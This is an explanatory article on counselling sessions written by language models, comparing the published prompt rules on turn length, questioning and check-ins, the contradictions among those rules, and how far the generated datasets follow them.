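# Counselling dialogues written by language models: rules for turn length, questioning and check-ins, and how well they hold

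## Why models write counselling sessions and what good sessions look like

A synthetic counselling dialogue is an invented session in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes both the counsellor's and the client's words. Researchers now generate thousands of these dialogues. To make them resemble real sessions, they tell the model how long each turn should be (a turn is everything one speaker says before the other speaks), how many questions the counsellor should ask, and when the counsellor should check that the client feels understood. Most projects have measured only how well the dialogues read, but a dialogue can read well and still break half of these rules.

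### Why the sessions are invented

Transcripts of real sessions are hard to get. Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, cite privacy laws in the United States, the European Union and China, and note that clinics did not routinely record or transcribe sessions in the past. Removing names from existing transcripts is slow, and a client's story can identify the client even without a name. Qiu and Lan (2025), in *PsyDial*, had access to 2,382 real text sessions in Chinese, which have not been released in full because of privacy concerns. They knew of no name-detection software suited to counselling text, so they removed every client turn and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new ones to fit the real counsellors' turns. They then edited the counsellors' turns as well.

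Other groups start with far less material. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) generated 760 sessions from 76 therapy transcripts, all from six patients at one university clinic.

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for the generated sessions: training models, giving trainees practice with a simulated client, and testing counselling systems before anyone in distress uses them. Vu's and Mandal's groups both used their invented sessions for training, so that Llama 3, a small open model, would answer as a counsellor. Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, tested systems with simulated clients because recruiting people with mental health problems would have exposed them to possibly harmful replies.

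How a dialogue will be used affects which broken rules matter. A simulated client who reveals everything in the second message gives a trainee little practice at drawing people out, while a counsellor who asks four questions at a time is mostly a problem when the transcript is used to train a model.

### Two ways to generate a session

In script generation, one model writes both sides of the whole session in a single output. One prompt describes the client, how each speaker should behave and roughly how long the session should be. Mandal and colleagues supply a client profile, a list of counselling strategies taken from a real session, and a graph of how the client's thoughts, feelings and behaviours affect one another (for example, fear of judgement triggers overthinking). CACTUS, a set of 31,577 scripted sessions that several later projects use for comparison, starts from an intake form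 and a treatment plan aimed at one particular healthier thought. When the model writes the client's opening line, it already has the plan for where the client will end up. Gong and colleagues found that scripts often stopped too early or ran far too long until the prompt spelled out a structure for the conversation.

Role-play generation uses two separately prompted models, one for each speaker. Vu and colleagues give the client model a personal background and questionnaire results, and the counsellor model a set of therapeutic guidelines. The counsellor model writes the opening turn, and the two models then alternate, each receiving the full conversation so far and writing one turn. The session ends when the counsellor model produces an end marker, which is allowed only after a set minimum length. A script then removes repetitions and stray explanations. A typical short session took about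 three minutes to generate on the group's own machines.

The client and counsellor models sometimes start with shared information about the client. One counsellor prompt in *MAGneT* (2025), which splits the counsellor's work among several models, contains the client's details and reason for seeking help alongside the conversation. The counsellor model in *Move by Move* (2026) also receives an intake record. This is fairly realistic, since human counsellors read intake notes too, but it means the counsellor model can respond to something the client has not yet brought up.

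Projects also disagree about who may end a role-play. Vu and colleagues leave it to the counsellor model. In *CATCH* (2025), another generation framework, the client model ends the session, after at least 20 turns, once the client's negative thoughts have resolved or the client needs no more counselling, so every session that ends by this rule ends well. The client also decides in *Move by Move*, which instructs the counsellor not to initiate an ending. Chiu and colleagues stop at a fixed length or when either model emits an end marker. Gong and colleagues use a program that looks for signs of farewell, with a cap of 150 turns, which their paired models often reached because they failed to find a stopping point.

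Papers count turns differently, so these lengths are easy to misread. Vu and colleagues give an average of 17 turns for one of their datasets, and Mandal and colleagues list the same dataset at 34, because Vu's group counts a counsellor turn and the client's turn as one. Such a pair is better called an exchange. Vu's minimum of 15 "turns" is therefore about 30 when each speaker's turn is counted separately. The real sessions that Qiu and Lan worked from average 38.7 exchanges, or about 77 turns, while Mandal's synthetic sessions average 40 turns.

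It is not settled whether scripts or role-play work better. CACTUS adopted scripts after human raters found them more natural than role-play, while Vu and colleagues used role-play so that each speaker would respond from its own knowledge and aims. Role-play makes rules easier to enforce, because the program can resend the instructions with every turn and check each reply before the other model receives it. However, client models in role-play can slip into the counsellor's role after several turns, as Gong and colleagues observed.

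### The norms behind the rules

Most conduct rules in these prompts come from ordinary counselling technique. An open question invites the client to describe something ("What was that week like?"), and a closed one asks for a fact or a yes or no ("Did you sleep?"). A reflection restates the meaning or feeling of what the client said, without asking anything. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, separate simple reflections, which add little to the client's words, from complex ones, which add substantial meaning or emphasis. In their example, a client is enraged by a relative's third speeding ticket in three months, and "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection while "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one. They also count a summary, which combines several client statements, as a reflection. A check-in is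 a short question about whether the counsellor and client understand each other or how the client is finding the session.

In a good session, the counsellor gives the client room to set the pace and does not press for more than the client is ready to tell. Gong and colleagues include this in their counsellor instructions. In a script, though, one model writes both the client, who has a secret, and the counsellor, who is not supposed to know it, so gradual disclosure depends on the model not bringing the secret out too early.

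Chiu and colleagues count questions among the marks of high-quality sessions, along with reflective listening and support for the client's decisions. They associate poor sessions with weak listening and unsolicited advice. Questions become a problem when the counsellor asks several in a row without showing any understanding of the answers. The session then works roughly like an interrogation, because each question sets the topic and much of the shape of the answer, and the counsellor ends up choosing everything the client talks about. In the scoring system of Moyers and colleagues, many fact-finding questions can lower the rating for partnership, and asking only information-seeking questions is an example of the lowest level of empathy. Qiu and Lan describe their real sessions as putting active listening ahead of frequent questioning, and the clients in them write longer turns than the counsellors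 do.

### The reflection-to-question ratio

In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change a behaviour such as drinking by drawing out their own reasons for change, coders measure this balance by dividing the total number of reflections by the total number of questions. Moyers and colleagues set 1:1 as the threshold for fair practice and 2:1 for good. Their 2015 manual is still current. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from the University of New Mexico centre that produced the instrument, lists 4.2 as the latest version, and Brewer & Bristow Training's *MITI Coding Online O. Brewer* advertises a course in 4.2.1 for May 2026.

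The ratio depends on how questions and reflections are counted. Each counsellor turn counts for at most one question and one reflection, however many it contains. "Is that right?" after a reflection counts as a question. A line that only sets up a question ("You mentioned your sister") does not count as a reflection. A question that invites the client to help steer the session is coded separately, as seeking collaboration, and does not count towards the ratio.

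In an invented extract of six turns, a client writes that she has hardly slept since starting a new job. The counsellor replies, "How many hours do you get? Do you wake in the night?" She answers that she gets four or five hours and lies awake going over what she said in meetings. The counsellor says, "You mentioned meetings. Do you speak up in them much?" She says she doesn't if she can help it, because everyone else seems to know what they are doing. The counsellor replies, "I know a new job is hard. Have you talked to your manager?"

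The two questions in the counsellor's opening turn count as one. The remark about meetings only sets up a question, so that turn also adds one. The sympathy at the end is general support, which this system doesn't code, so only the question after it counts. The total is three questions and no reflections, which makes the ratio of reflections to questions zero. The client reveals more each time, but the counsellor doesn't take up any of it.

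The same client tells a different counsellor that she has hardly slept since starting a new job. The counsellor replies, "The job comes home with you." She agrees and writes that she lies awake going over what she said in meetings. The counsellor answers, "You replay them, hunting for the thing you got wrong. Is that right?" More or less, she writes, because everyone else seems to know what they are doing. The counsellor then sums up, "So at night you go back over the meetings, and by day you feel like the only person in the room who is guessing. Where would you like to start?"

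This version has three reflections, the last of which is also a summary, and one question, the check-in "Is that right?" The closing invitation counts as seeking collaboration, not as a question. The ratio of reflections to questions is therefore 3:1, well within the good range. A strict coder might treat the summary as part of the invitation, making the ratio 2:1, which is still good. But a program that counted question marks would find two questions and report 3:2, below the threshold for good. A ratio computed by software is therefore hard to interpret without a note on how the software treats check-ins, and a prompt that demands both regular check-ins and few questions contains conflicting instructions. In the rewrite, the counsellor also no longer learns how many hours the client sleeps, which a counsellor sometimes needs to know.

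Six turns are far too few for a real score, since coders normally work from 20 minutes of a session. The thresholds rest on expert opinion, and Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds lack normative or validity data. They also designed the system for sessions that aim to change a particular behaviour, and the sleepless client has no such behaviour to change. Many synthetic datasets instead imitate cognitive behavioural therapy, which works by testing and revising unhelpful thoughts. For those datasets, the 2:1 threshold can help identify sessions that read like interrogations, but meeting it is weak evidence of good therapy.

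### Two clinical scales

The scores that projects report usually come from other measures. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale measures a counsellor's general skills and skill in cognitive behavioural therapy methods, with each item scored from 0 to 6. The Working Alliance Inventory measures how far counsellor and client agree on the goals and tasks of therapy and how strong their bond is. Mandal and colleagues use a version scored from 1 to 7.

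Neither scale measures compliance with a prompt. Mandal and colleagues had GPT-4o apply both to sessions from 18 combinations of input and prompting method. Average session length ranged from 30 to 45 turns across the combinations, but the interpersonal effectiveness score stayed between 5.92 and 6.00, and the strategy score between 4.00 and 4.03. If the prompt had set a length of 40 turns, these two scores would not have shown which combinations missed it. Similarly, a counsellor who breaks a two-sentence limit in every turn can still score highly for understanding the client.

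## What published prompts tell the model to do

Several groups that generate counselling sessions have published their prompts in full. The prompts show how each group wanted its counsellor and client to behave, and how much it left unspecified. Checking whether the model followed the instructions requires counts from the finished dialogues.

### Rules written to repair pilot sessions

Mandal and colleagues published one of the longest sets of rules. They first wrote pilot dialogues and asked experts to review them. The clients used advanced clinical terms and agreed too easily, the counsellors hurried, and the dialogues felt mechanical. In response, the group wrote five constraints for the dialogue as a whole, twelve guidelines for the counsellor and six for the client. Clinicians contributed directly to the guidelines.

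Some of the rules slow the session down. Neither speaker may move to a new topic or conclusion in consecutive turns, and both must use three to five sentences when they explain an experience, a feeling or an idea from therapy. The counsellor must put understanding and rapport before any technique. Other rules aim to make the dialogue less mechanical. The counsellor may not reuse exact phrasing and may not end every turn with a question, because the dialogue "should not feel like an interview". Check-ins should be periodic, not at the end of every turn.

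The client rules are meant to prevent the agreeable, over-insightful client seen in the pilots. Early in the session, the client must give brief, surface-level answers and tell a detailed story only after the counsellor asks for more. When the counsellor offers an interpretation, a suggestion or a new way of seeing something, the client must first show confusion, scepticism, partial resistance or trouble applying it, and may not fully agree in the next turn. The prompt also includes a bad and a good snippet for each of four common faults, including a client who agrees too quickly and a counsellor who jumps to a new topic.

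These rules are reasonable individually, but they conflict with each other. All the sample check-ins are questions, so the rule on check-ins works against the rule on questions. If the counsellor offers a new interpretation and then uses the sample check-in "does this make sense?", the client can't simply say yes, because the guidelines give "yeah that makes sense" as an example of a forbidden reply. The client therefore has to raise a difficulty every time. A client who objects to every suggestion may be more believable than one who accepts them all, but the responses are still formulaic.

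### How long a turn should be

The groups set different limits on how much a counsellor should say at a time. Vu and colleagues allow the counsellor fewer than 64 words and set the client's limit at twice that. In *Interactive Agents*, Qiu and Lan (2024) limit both speakers to one or two sentences. They used these prompts to generate SimPsyDial, a set of 1,000 Chinese role-play sessions with GPT-4 as both speakers. *CATCH* gives the counsellor two sentences, or three to five in the closing reply.

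Gong and colleagues imitate a text-message crisis line. Their counsellor writes one to three sentences a turn, and in the script version client messages can be at most 160 characters. *PsychEval* (2026), a collection of Chinese sessions that GPT-5 wrote from 369 published case reports, sets no numerical limit on turn length and gives only an instruction to use concise language.

| Prompt | Counsellor's turn | Client's turn | Counsellor's questions | Length of session |
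|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | 3–5 sentences when explaining | The same, but brief early on | Not at the end of every turn | At least 40 turns |
| Vu and colleagues | Under 64 words | Under 128 words | Only after using a counselling skill | At least 20 turns |
| Qiu and Lan | 1–2 sentences | 1–2 sentences | Try one at a time | 50 exchanges |
| *CATCH* | Up to 2 sentences | No number | Open, not closed | A set number for each stage |
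| Gong and colleagues (script) | 1–3 sentences | Up to 160 characters | No number | 60–80 messages |
| *PsychEval* | "Concise" | No number | At most one per turn | 25–70 exchanges |

A three-sentence explanation from a counsellor follows the rules of Mandal's group and Gong's group, and is probably under 64 words. It is too long under the rules of Qiu and Lan and, except in the closing reply, those of *CATCH*. The rules differ partly because of the medium. Mandal's prompt calls for sounds such as "mm-hm" and "um", so it seems to be meant for speech, and people say more in a spoken turn than they type into a phone. Even so, models trained on different datasets from this group will learn different lengths for a normal reply.

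The limits also control turn length less tightly than they appear to. A limit on the number of sentences still permits a single sentence of 70 words. Vu's group allows the client longer turns than the counsellor, but the client's 128-word limit is only a maximum, so a five-word answer also complies.

### Questions, empathy and pace

*PsychEval* limits each counsellor turn to one question and labels this a hard rule. Qiu and Lan more softly tell the counsellor to "try to ask one question at a time". Either rule stops a counsellor from stacking four questions in a turn, but neither stops a session from becoming an interrogation. A counsellor could ask one question in every turn except the last, where the final line cannot be a question, and still obey *PsychEval*'s rule. Cutting three questions in a turn to one also leaves the reflection-to-question ratio unchanged, because the ratio counts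 at most one question per turn.

Vu and colleagues instruct their counsellor to avoid "simply asking questions" and to use a skill from cognitive behavioural therapy before asking anything. The listed skills begin with validating the client's feelings and identifying a key thought, but they also include "Pose Challenge or Reflection", which the prompt describes as raising open-ended questions. A model can therefore follow the rule by asking one question before another.

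*CATCH* instructs the counsellor to prefer open questions and avoid closed ones. Taken literally, this rule excludes most check-ins, since "is that right?" is a closed question. The published sample session contains several such questions, so either the rule has an unstated exception or the model did not follow it.

The prompts give opposite advice about how to open a session. Qiu and Lan tell the counsellor to avoid empathy, restating and affirming in the early stage, and to use questions to explore the real reasons for the client's problems. The aim may be to suppress the automatic sympathy that chatbots tend to produce. But restating is roughly what a simple reflection does, so a counsellor who follows this advice can do little at the start except ask questions. *CATCH* calls for warmth and empathy at that stage, and Mandal's group calls for emotional safety. If someone scored the first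 ten turns of each dataset for empathy, a low score for SimPsyDial could mean that the model had followed Qiu and Lan's instructions.

The prompts also differ on pace. Gong and colleagues tell the counsellor not to stay on one topic for more than two or three iterations, while *PsychEval* allots several exchanges to each item on the session's agenda, for example five to ten.

### Which rules can become tests

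How hard a rule is to check depends mostly on how much of the session the checker has to read. Some rules, such as the 64-word limit of Vu's group, can be checked one turn at a time. A program removes the speaker label and the end marker, splits the counsellor's turn at the spaces, and passes the turn if it has 63 words or fewer. The compliance rate is the share of counsellor turns that pass.

Somebody still has to decide how a program should count words, sentences and questions. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so the program would have to count characters. Sentences are harder to count than words. The output format in the prompt from Mandal's group includes the client line "Uh... I'm okay, I guess. Just kind of tired." A person would probably count two sentences, but a program that splits at every run of full stops counts three. Questions are harder still, because "What happened,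 and how did you feel?" has one question mark but asks two things.

Frequency rules apply to a whole session, so they can't be checked on a single turn. The clearest example is "periodically". A session with 20 counsellor turns could count as passing if every run of six consecutive counsellor turns contains at least one check-in, and at least two other counsellor turns separate one check-in from the next. Sessions that pass will have between three and seven check-ins, spread fairly evenly. The numbers six and two are a judgement, and a clinician might prefer others, but exact numbers are easier to dispute than "periodically". Each session produces only one pass or fail, so a group needs many sessions before the compliance rate means much.

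Responsive rules depend on what the other speaker has just said. In *PsychEval*, the client may use the profile only when the counsellor asks. To test this rule, a checker lists the facts in the client's profile before the session is generated. The checker then finds the client turn where each fact first appears and reads the counsellor turn before it. The fact passes if the counsellor asked about that topic or invited the client to say more about it.

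Suppose the sleepless client from the earlier example lost her previous job after a mistake in a meeting. The counsellor asks how many hours she sleeps, and she replies, "Four or five, and I got fired from my last job." Mentioning the dismissal breaks the rule because the question covers only her sleep. If the counsellor had asked what worried her about meetings, the same disclosure would have been allowed. A person or a model has to judge whether a question covers a topic, so some apparent violations will be the judge's mistakes.

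Compliance with responsive rules also has to be measured only over the turns where the rule applies. The ban on instant agreement applies only after the counsellor has suggested or interpreted something, so the checker has to find those places and then read the client's next turn. A session in which the counsellor never does either passes automatically, and a dataset full of such sessions would have a perfect compliance rate without showing whether the client avoids instant agreement. The rate should therefore be reported with the number of turns where the rule applied.

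A disclosure rule for the client affects the counsellor too, who has to ask for any information the client is told not to volunteer. The *PsychEval* prompt also requires the counsellor to draw out every detail of the client's profile that bears on the agenda. With one question allowed per turn, this comes close to prescribing an interview. The version from Mandal and colleagues is less strict. The client may open up after an invitation to reflect as well as after a direct question, and the counsellor doesn't have to uncover everything.

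### Faults in the wording

A counsellor can obey the rule against ending every turn with a question and still end 19 out of 20 turns with one. The rule also covers only the end of the turn, so it allows "What was that like? It must have been hard", although the client will still answer the question. A tighter rule might allow questions in no more than half of the counsellor's turns, and never in three in a row. Vu and colleagues leave a similar loophole when they tell the client to use filler words such as "uh" but not to abuse them "in every utterance".

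Some prompts contain examples that conflict with their own rules. The prompt from Vu and colleagues discourages merely asking questions, but its three sample counsellor turns all end in a question and none contains a reflection. In one, the counsellor says that the client mentioned difficulty sleeping, but only to set up a question about how this affects her energy during the day. Of the other two, one opens with a greeting and the other with a proposal to talk about things the client enjoys.

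*PsychEval* has the same problem with stock phrases. Its prompt includes two warnings against repeating "it sounds like", but uses the phrase in a sample greeting and at the start of its example of validating a feeling. One of its sample replies to a reluctant client also contains two questions in a row, which breaks the strict limit of one question per reply. Models tend to copy the form of the examples in a prompt, so these inconsistencies could affect the output more than a vague rule would.

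Elsewhere two rules contradict each other outright:

- *PsychEval* allows one question per counsellor turn, and a few lines later allows two when the counsellor uses Socratic questioning, a technique the prompt wants used very often. Its client reveals things only when asked, but must also wander off the subject once or twice a session to tell a related story.
- Mandal and colleagues require three to five sentences from a client who explains an experience, and a brief description from a client early in the session. A client who explains an experience early on can't obey both.
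- Qiu and Lan list empathy among the counsellor's skills and want the client's emotions stabilised before any exploration, in the same prompt that rules out empathy early on.
- Gong and colleagues want at least 50 exchanges before the session winds down, but assign this exploration to messages 7 to 60. That is 54 messages, or 27 exchanges. The whole conversation may have at most 80 messages, which makes 40 exchanges.
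- *CATCH* uses "turn" for a single speaker's contribution in its length limit and for a client–counsellor pair in its count of turns. The opening stage must consist of complete pairs and also begin and end with the client, which is impossible if the speakers alternate.

The instructions in Gong and colleagues' role-play prompt conflict less directly. The counsellor should vary its style between validating, exploring and clarifying, but the closing task description lists seven things for the next message to do, including asking follow-up questions. A model that treats the list as a checklist will ask a question in every message.

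A prompt can also conflict with the program that uses it. Vu and colleagues tell the counsellor model that the session must have at least 20 turns before it may write the end marker, but their program accepts the marker once the count passes 15, so a session can end at 17 turns even though the prompt forbids it.

These contradictions leave the compliance rate undefined. If a client describes a bad week in two sentences at the start of a session, the turn follows the rule on brevity but breaks the rule on explanations. Scorers must decide which rule takes precedence, and those who decide differently will publish different rates for the same dialogues.

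### From single turns to whole sessions

Even if the counsellor obeys a rule in most turns, many sessions can still contain a violation. Suppose a session has 20 counsellor turns, and each obeys the word limit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is *p*²⁰. At *p* = 0.98 this is about 0.67, so about a third of sessions contain at least one violation. At *p* = 0.95 it is about 0.36. For 90% of sessions to have no violations, the counsellor would have to obey the limit in about 99.5% of turns.

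Longer sessions are more likely to contain a violation. *PsychEval* specifies 25 to 70 exchanges, each with one counsellor turn. If each turn follows a rule 98% of the time, about 60% of the shortest sessions would have no violations, compared with only about 24% of the longest. Adding rules has the same effect. If each of 20 turns has to satisfy five separate rules, and each rule holds 98% of the time, only about 13% of sessions have no violations. The prompt from Mandal and colleagues has twelve guidelines for the counsellor alone, although several of them concern the whole session and would need a separate test.

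The calculation assumes that violations are independent, which is unrealistic. In role-play, a long reply in the history may encourage more long replies. Some clients invite longer answers than others. A turn that has to summarise the session and set homework is more likely to overrun than one in the middle. In a script, a style set early can persist to the end.

When violations cluster, more sessions are free of them than the formula predicts. In 100 sessions of 20 counsellor turns each, a per-turn rate of 98% means that 40 of the 2,000 turns break the rule. If each violation falls in a different session, 60 sessions are clean. If the violations take up every counsellor turn in two sessions, the other 98 are clean. The formula assumes that violations are independent and predicts about 67 clean sessions, which is towards the low end of that range.

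Whether violations are scattered or clustered matters for some uses of the dialogues but not others. Mandal and colleagues trained their model on 14,597 separate counsellor replies, each with the conversation that led up to it. For that use, if 2% of replies are bad, 2% of the training examples are bad, however they are spread. A group that discards every session with a violation would lose 40 sessions in the scattered case and two in the clustered one. A trainee who practises with a single simulated client would meet a small lapse fairly often in the scattered case. In the clustered case, the client would break the rule in every turn of one session in fifty.

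## What counts from finished dialogues show

Hardly any group reports how often its dialogues obey the prompt. Several have published related figures on how many counsellor turns end in a question mark, what each turn mainly does, how long turns and sessions are, and when clients talk most. Some of these datasets had no rule about what was counted, so their figures describe a model's habits, which still matter because any rule has to overcome them.

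### Turns that end in a question

*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) reports that, in two synthetic Chinese datasets, 43.9% of counsellor turns in CPsyCounD and 67.4% in PsyDTCorpus end in a question mark. PsyDTCorpus sessions average 18 exchanges, so a typical one has about 12 counsellor turns ending in a question. The paper gives no matching figure for human counsellors, so it isn't clear how far either dataset departs from normal practice.

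On average, PsyDTCorpus and CPsyCounD both satisfy the rule of Mandal and colleagues that the counsellor must not end every turn with a question, though PsyDTCorpus would fail a rule that allowed questions in at most half of the turns. But Qi and Inaba print one session from each dataset in which every counsellor turn ends with a question, ten turns in the PsyDTCorpus session and eight in the CPsyCounD session. They use these sessions to illustrate a formula in which the counsellor sympathises and then asks something.

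These two sessions are extreme. If each turn independently had the dataset's average chance of ending in a question, about 2% of ten-turn sessions in PsyDTCorpus and about one in 700 eight-turn sessions in CPsyCounD would look like this. The actual proportions are probably higher, since turns within a session tend to resemble each other.

The client in the PsyDTCorpus session feels guilty about the fruit and milk tea that a boyfriend keeps buying. The counsellor shows some understanding, and begins one turn with the reflection "You place great importance on fairness and equality", but every client turn answers a question. A generous coder might count four reflections and eight questions in the session, not counting two questions that invite the client to help decide what to do next. That gives a ratio of reflections to questions of 1:2, half the threshold for fair practice.

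### What each counsellor turn mainly does

Gong and colleagues sorted the counsellor turns in eleven sets of dialogues into eight categories. Three of the sets have human counsellors. ESConv has 1,300 English chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. AnnoMI has 133 demonstrations of motivational interviewing, transcribed from training videos. *PsyDial* keeps the turns of real counsellors, lightly rewritten by a model. The table gives percentages of counsellor turns, with some of the smaller categories combined.

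| Dialogues | Question | Affirmation | Reflection or restatement | Suggestion | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human) | 23.8 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 14.5 | 35.2 |
| AnnoMI (human, performed) | 20.6 | 17.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 45.1 |
| *PsyDial* (human counsellor, edited) | 25.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| *PsychEval* | 47.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 46.6 | 2.7 |
| CACTUS | 26.2 | 25.2 | 12.0 | 32.5 | 4.1 |
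| SimPsyDial | 17.6 | 17.1 | 9.3 | 49.0 | 6.9 |
| Gong and colleagues, role-play | 4.7 | 47.5 | 4.7 | 38.2 | 5.0 |
| Gong and colleagues, script | 14.1 | 50.1 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 10.5 |

Synthetic dialogues differ from human ones most consistently in how much advice the counsellor gives. Suggestions account for 6% to 15% of turns in the three human sets and 18% to 49% in the eight synthetic ones. Questions account for 21% to 25% of turns in the human sets and 5% to 47% in the synthetic ones, so some synthetic sets have more questions than the human sets and others have fewer. A prompt writer who guards only against excessive questioning may therefore miss the excessive advice that all the synthetic sets seem to share.

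Some of these figures follow from the prompts. The *PsychEval* prompt instructs the counsellor to use Socratic questioning very often, and nearly half of the counsellor's turns are questions, with almost all the rest suggestions. The SimPsyDial figures are harder to explain, because its prompt prioritises questions over empathy at first, yet suggestions outnumber questions by almost three to one. The counsellor may still have followed the prompt, because the instruction covers only the early stage and the table covers whole sessions.

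In the role-play dialogues of Gong and colleagues, the counsellor asks too few questions. An average session has about 23 counsellor turns. By these percentages, eleven mainly affirm the client, nine mainly suggest something and one mainly asks a question. The counsellor's prompt includes instructions to ask follow-up questions in every message and to give no advice early in the conversation. If the labels describe the turns accurately, the counsellor model largely failed to follow the first instruction.

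### What one label per turn hides

The labels probably miss many questions, however. Each row of the full table adds up to about 100%, so every turn has exactly one label. A counsellor who writes "That sounds exhausting. What happened at work?" has both affirmed and asked, but the turn is labelled as only one of these.

Giving each turn only one label could undercount questions, as the PsyDTCorpus session shows. In the seventh turn, the counsellor suggests repaying the boyfriend's gifts with gratitude or time together, then asks how that sounds. Someone who had to choose one label would probably call this a suggestion. The tenth turn praises the client's idea before asking how the client feels about trying it, so it could be labelled affirmation. The session would then have at most eight question labels, although it contains ten question marks. A labeller who gave more weight to the opening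 sentence of each turn would record far fewer questions.

The 4.7% is therefore a minimum for the share of role-play turns that contain a question, and the true share could be several times higher. Counting question marks in the same dialogues would resolve most of this uncertainty, but Qi and Inaba counted them in two datasets that Gong and colleagues did not label. The figures for suggestions are also minimums, for both the human and synthetic sets. The gap in advice is wide enough that it is probably real, but counting every turn that contains a suggestion would be a safer test.

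Choosing a single label is also somewhat arbitrary. In a separate exercise by Qi and Inaba, two people labelled the same 318 counsellor utterances using a similar set of categories. Their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The reliability check that Gong and colleagues describe covers the emotion labels for client turns, not the strategy labels for counsellor turns.

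Single labels are especially misleading when used to calculate a reflection-to-question ratio. In the role-play dialogues, reflections and restatements make up 4.7% of turns, and so do questions. In *PsyDial*, each makes up 25%. Both ratios are 1:1, which would just reach the threshold for fair practice in motivational interviewing, even though the *PsyDial* counsellors do a good deal of both and the role-play labels record almost none of either. The two underlying rates therefore need to be reported with the ratio.

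### Which human sessions to compare with

Gong and colleagues use ESConv as their main human reference because it is public and has real people on both sides. Its supporters are crowdworkers trained in an emotional support method, not professional counsellors. They talk about themselves in 11.9% of turns, and another 20% of turns are greetings, small talk and the like. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that professional norms discourage both self-disclosure and small talk, so a synthetic counsellor who avoids them may be following good practice.

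ESConv is also a poor guide to reflection. Its ratio of reflections and restatements to questions is about 0.27, well below the fair threshold and lower than in CACTUS or SimPsyDial. A group that tuned its prompt to make the output match ESConv would get fewer reflections than it probably wants.

*PsyDial* is probably a better reference than AnnoMI for what a professional counsellor does in a text session. AnnoMI includes 23 demonstrations of poor technique, and 41% of its counsellor turns fall into the catch-all category, perhaps because spoken transcripts contain many short acknowledgements.

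The choice of reference also affects comparisons of variety. The two most common labels cover 94% of counsellor turns in the model-written *PsychEval* and 44% in the human dialogues of ESConv, but 59% in the model-written CACTUS and 62% in the human dialogues of AnnoMI. Gong and colleagues give a lower figure for ESConv, 34.6%, which appears to be the total for affirmation and suggestions, the two most common labels in their own scripts but not in ESConv.

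### How long the turns are

Vu and colleagues gave seven open models the same prompts, which included the 64-word limit on counsellor turns. They report their figures in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark.

| Model | Counsellor tokens per turn | Client tokens per turn | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|---|
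| Gemma 3 | 64.6 | 39.0 | 17.0 |
| Nemotron | 50.8 | 52.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 47.8 | 17.4 | 24.6 |
| Command A | 45.4 | 56.6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 38.3 | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| Mistral Large | 32.0 | 30.2 | 23.1 |
| QwQ | 29.0 | 23.6 | 18.6 |

Each model's average counsellor turn is below the length limit, and the longest average is more than twice the shortest. The models ran with different sampling settings, which may explain some of the difference, but the limit clearly didn't produce a common length.

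Gemma's average of 64.6 tokens is within the 64-word limit. English text usually has about four tokens for every three words, so 64.6 tokens is roughly 48 words. The exact conversion depends on how the software splits the text into tokens.

An average of 48 words per turn doesn't show how often a model broke the length limit. If every turn has exactly 48 words, none is too long. If 60% of turns have 30 words and 40% have 75, the average is still 48, but two turns in five are too long. The average only gives an upper bound on the share of violations. If a share *p* of turns have 64 words or more, those turns alone contribute at least 64*p* words to the average, so *p* can't exceed the average divided by 64. This means that at most about three quarters of Gemma's turns broke the limit, and at most about a third of QwQ's, which averaged about 22 words. These bounds are too loose to be of much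 use, and a program could count the actual violations in seconds.

The prompt allowed the client twice as many words as the counsellor, but the client's turns are longer on average with only two of the seven models, Command A and Nemotron. With Llama 3.3, the counsellor's turns are almost three times as long as the client's, the opposite of the pattern in the real sessions behind *PsyDial*. Giving the client a higher limit evidently doesn't make the client talk more, and a group that wants longer client turns would have to ask for them directly.

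### How long the sessions are

Mandal and colleagues asked for at least 40 turns, and their 760 sessions average 40.12. If every session reached 40 turns, the whole dataset would contain only about 90 turns beyond the minimum, so almost every session would have to stop at exactly 40. A model writing a script could conceivably do this, but it seems more likely that a fair number of sessions ended before 40 turns and longer ones raised the average.

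In another version, the model wrote out its reasoning before each turn. Sessions averaged about 30 turns, so at least a quarter of the sessions must have fallen short of the minimum. If no session was shorter than 20 turns, at least half did. The reasoning may have taken space or attention away from the dialogue, though Mandal and colleagues don't test this.

*PsychEval* specifies 25 to 70 exchanges a session. Gong and colleagues report an average of 49.1 turns, or about 24.6 exchanges, just under the minimum. Unless their processing removed some turns, many sessions must be too short, because any session in the middle of the range has to be balanced by others well below the minimum.

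Models seem to treat a minimum length as a target. Gong and colleagues saw something similar in their own scripts. Half of their script settings asked for 60 to 80 messages and the other half for 120 to 150. If the sessions are evenly divided, the minimums average 90 messages, or about 84 without the six or so automatic ones from the crisis line's system. The scripts average 86.6 messages from the two speakers. Sessions don't cluster near a maximum in the same way. SimPsyDial allowed up to 50 exchanges, but its sessions average about 13.

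It is hard to tell whether the sessions of Vu and colleagues comply with the prompt's minimum of 20 "turns", because the prompt doesn't specify whether these are single turns or exchanges. If they are single turns, the minimum is 10 exchanges and all seven averages are well above it, but if they are exchanges, five of the seven averages are below the minimum. The Qwen2.5 and Nemotron sessions average just over the minimum of 15 exchanges that the group's program enforced, so these models probably ended most sessions almost as soon as the program allowed.

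Hour-long text sessions between people have more exchanges than nearly all of these synthetic dialogues. Qi and Inaba give an average of 37.8 exchanges for PsyDial and 35.5 for KokoroChat, a set of Japanese role-plays in which trained counsellors play both parts. The four synthetic datasets they compare average between 5.6 and 18.1. A session that just meets the 40-turn minimum of Mandal's group has 20 exchanges, a little over half as many as an hour-long session between people. ESConv chats are shorter, at about 15 exchanges, so a synthetic session can look too short or about right depending on which dataset it is compared with.

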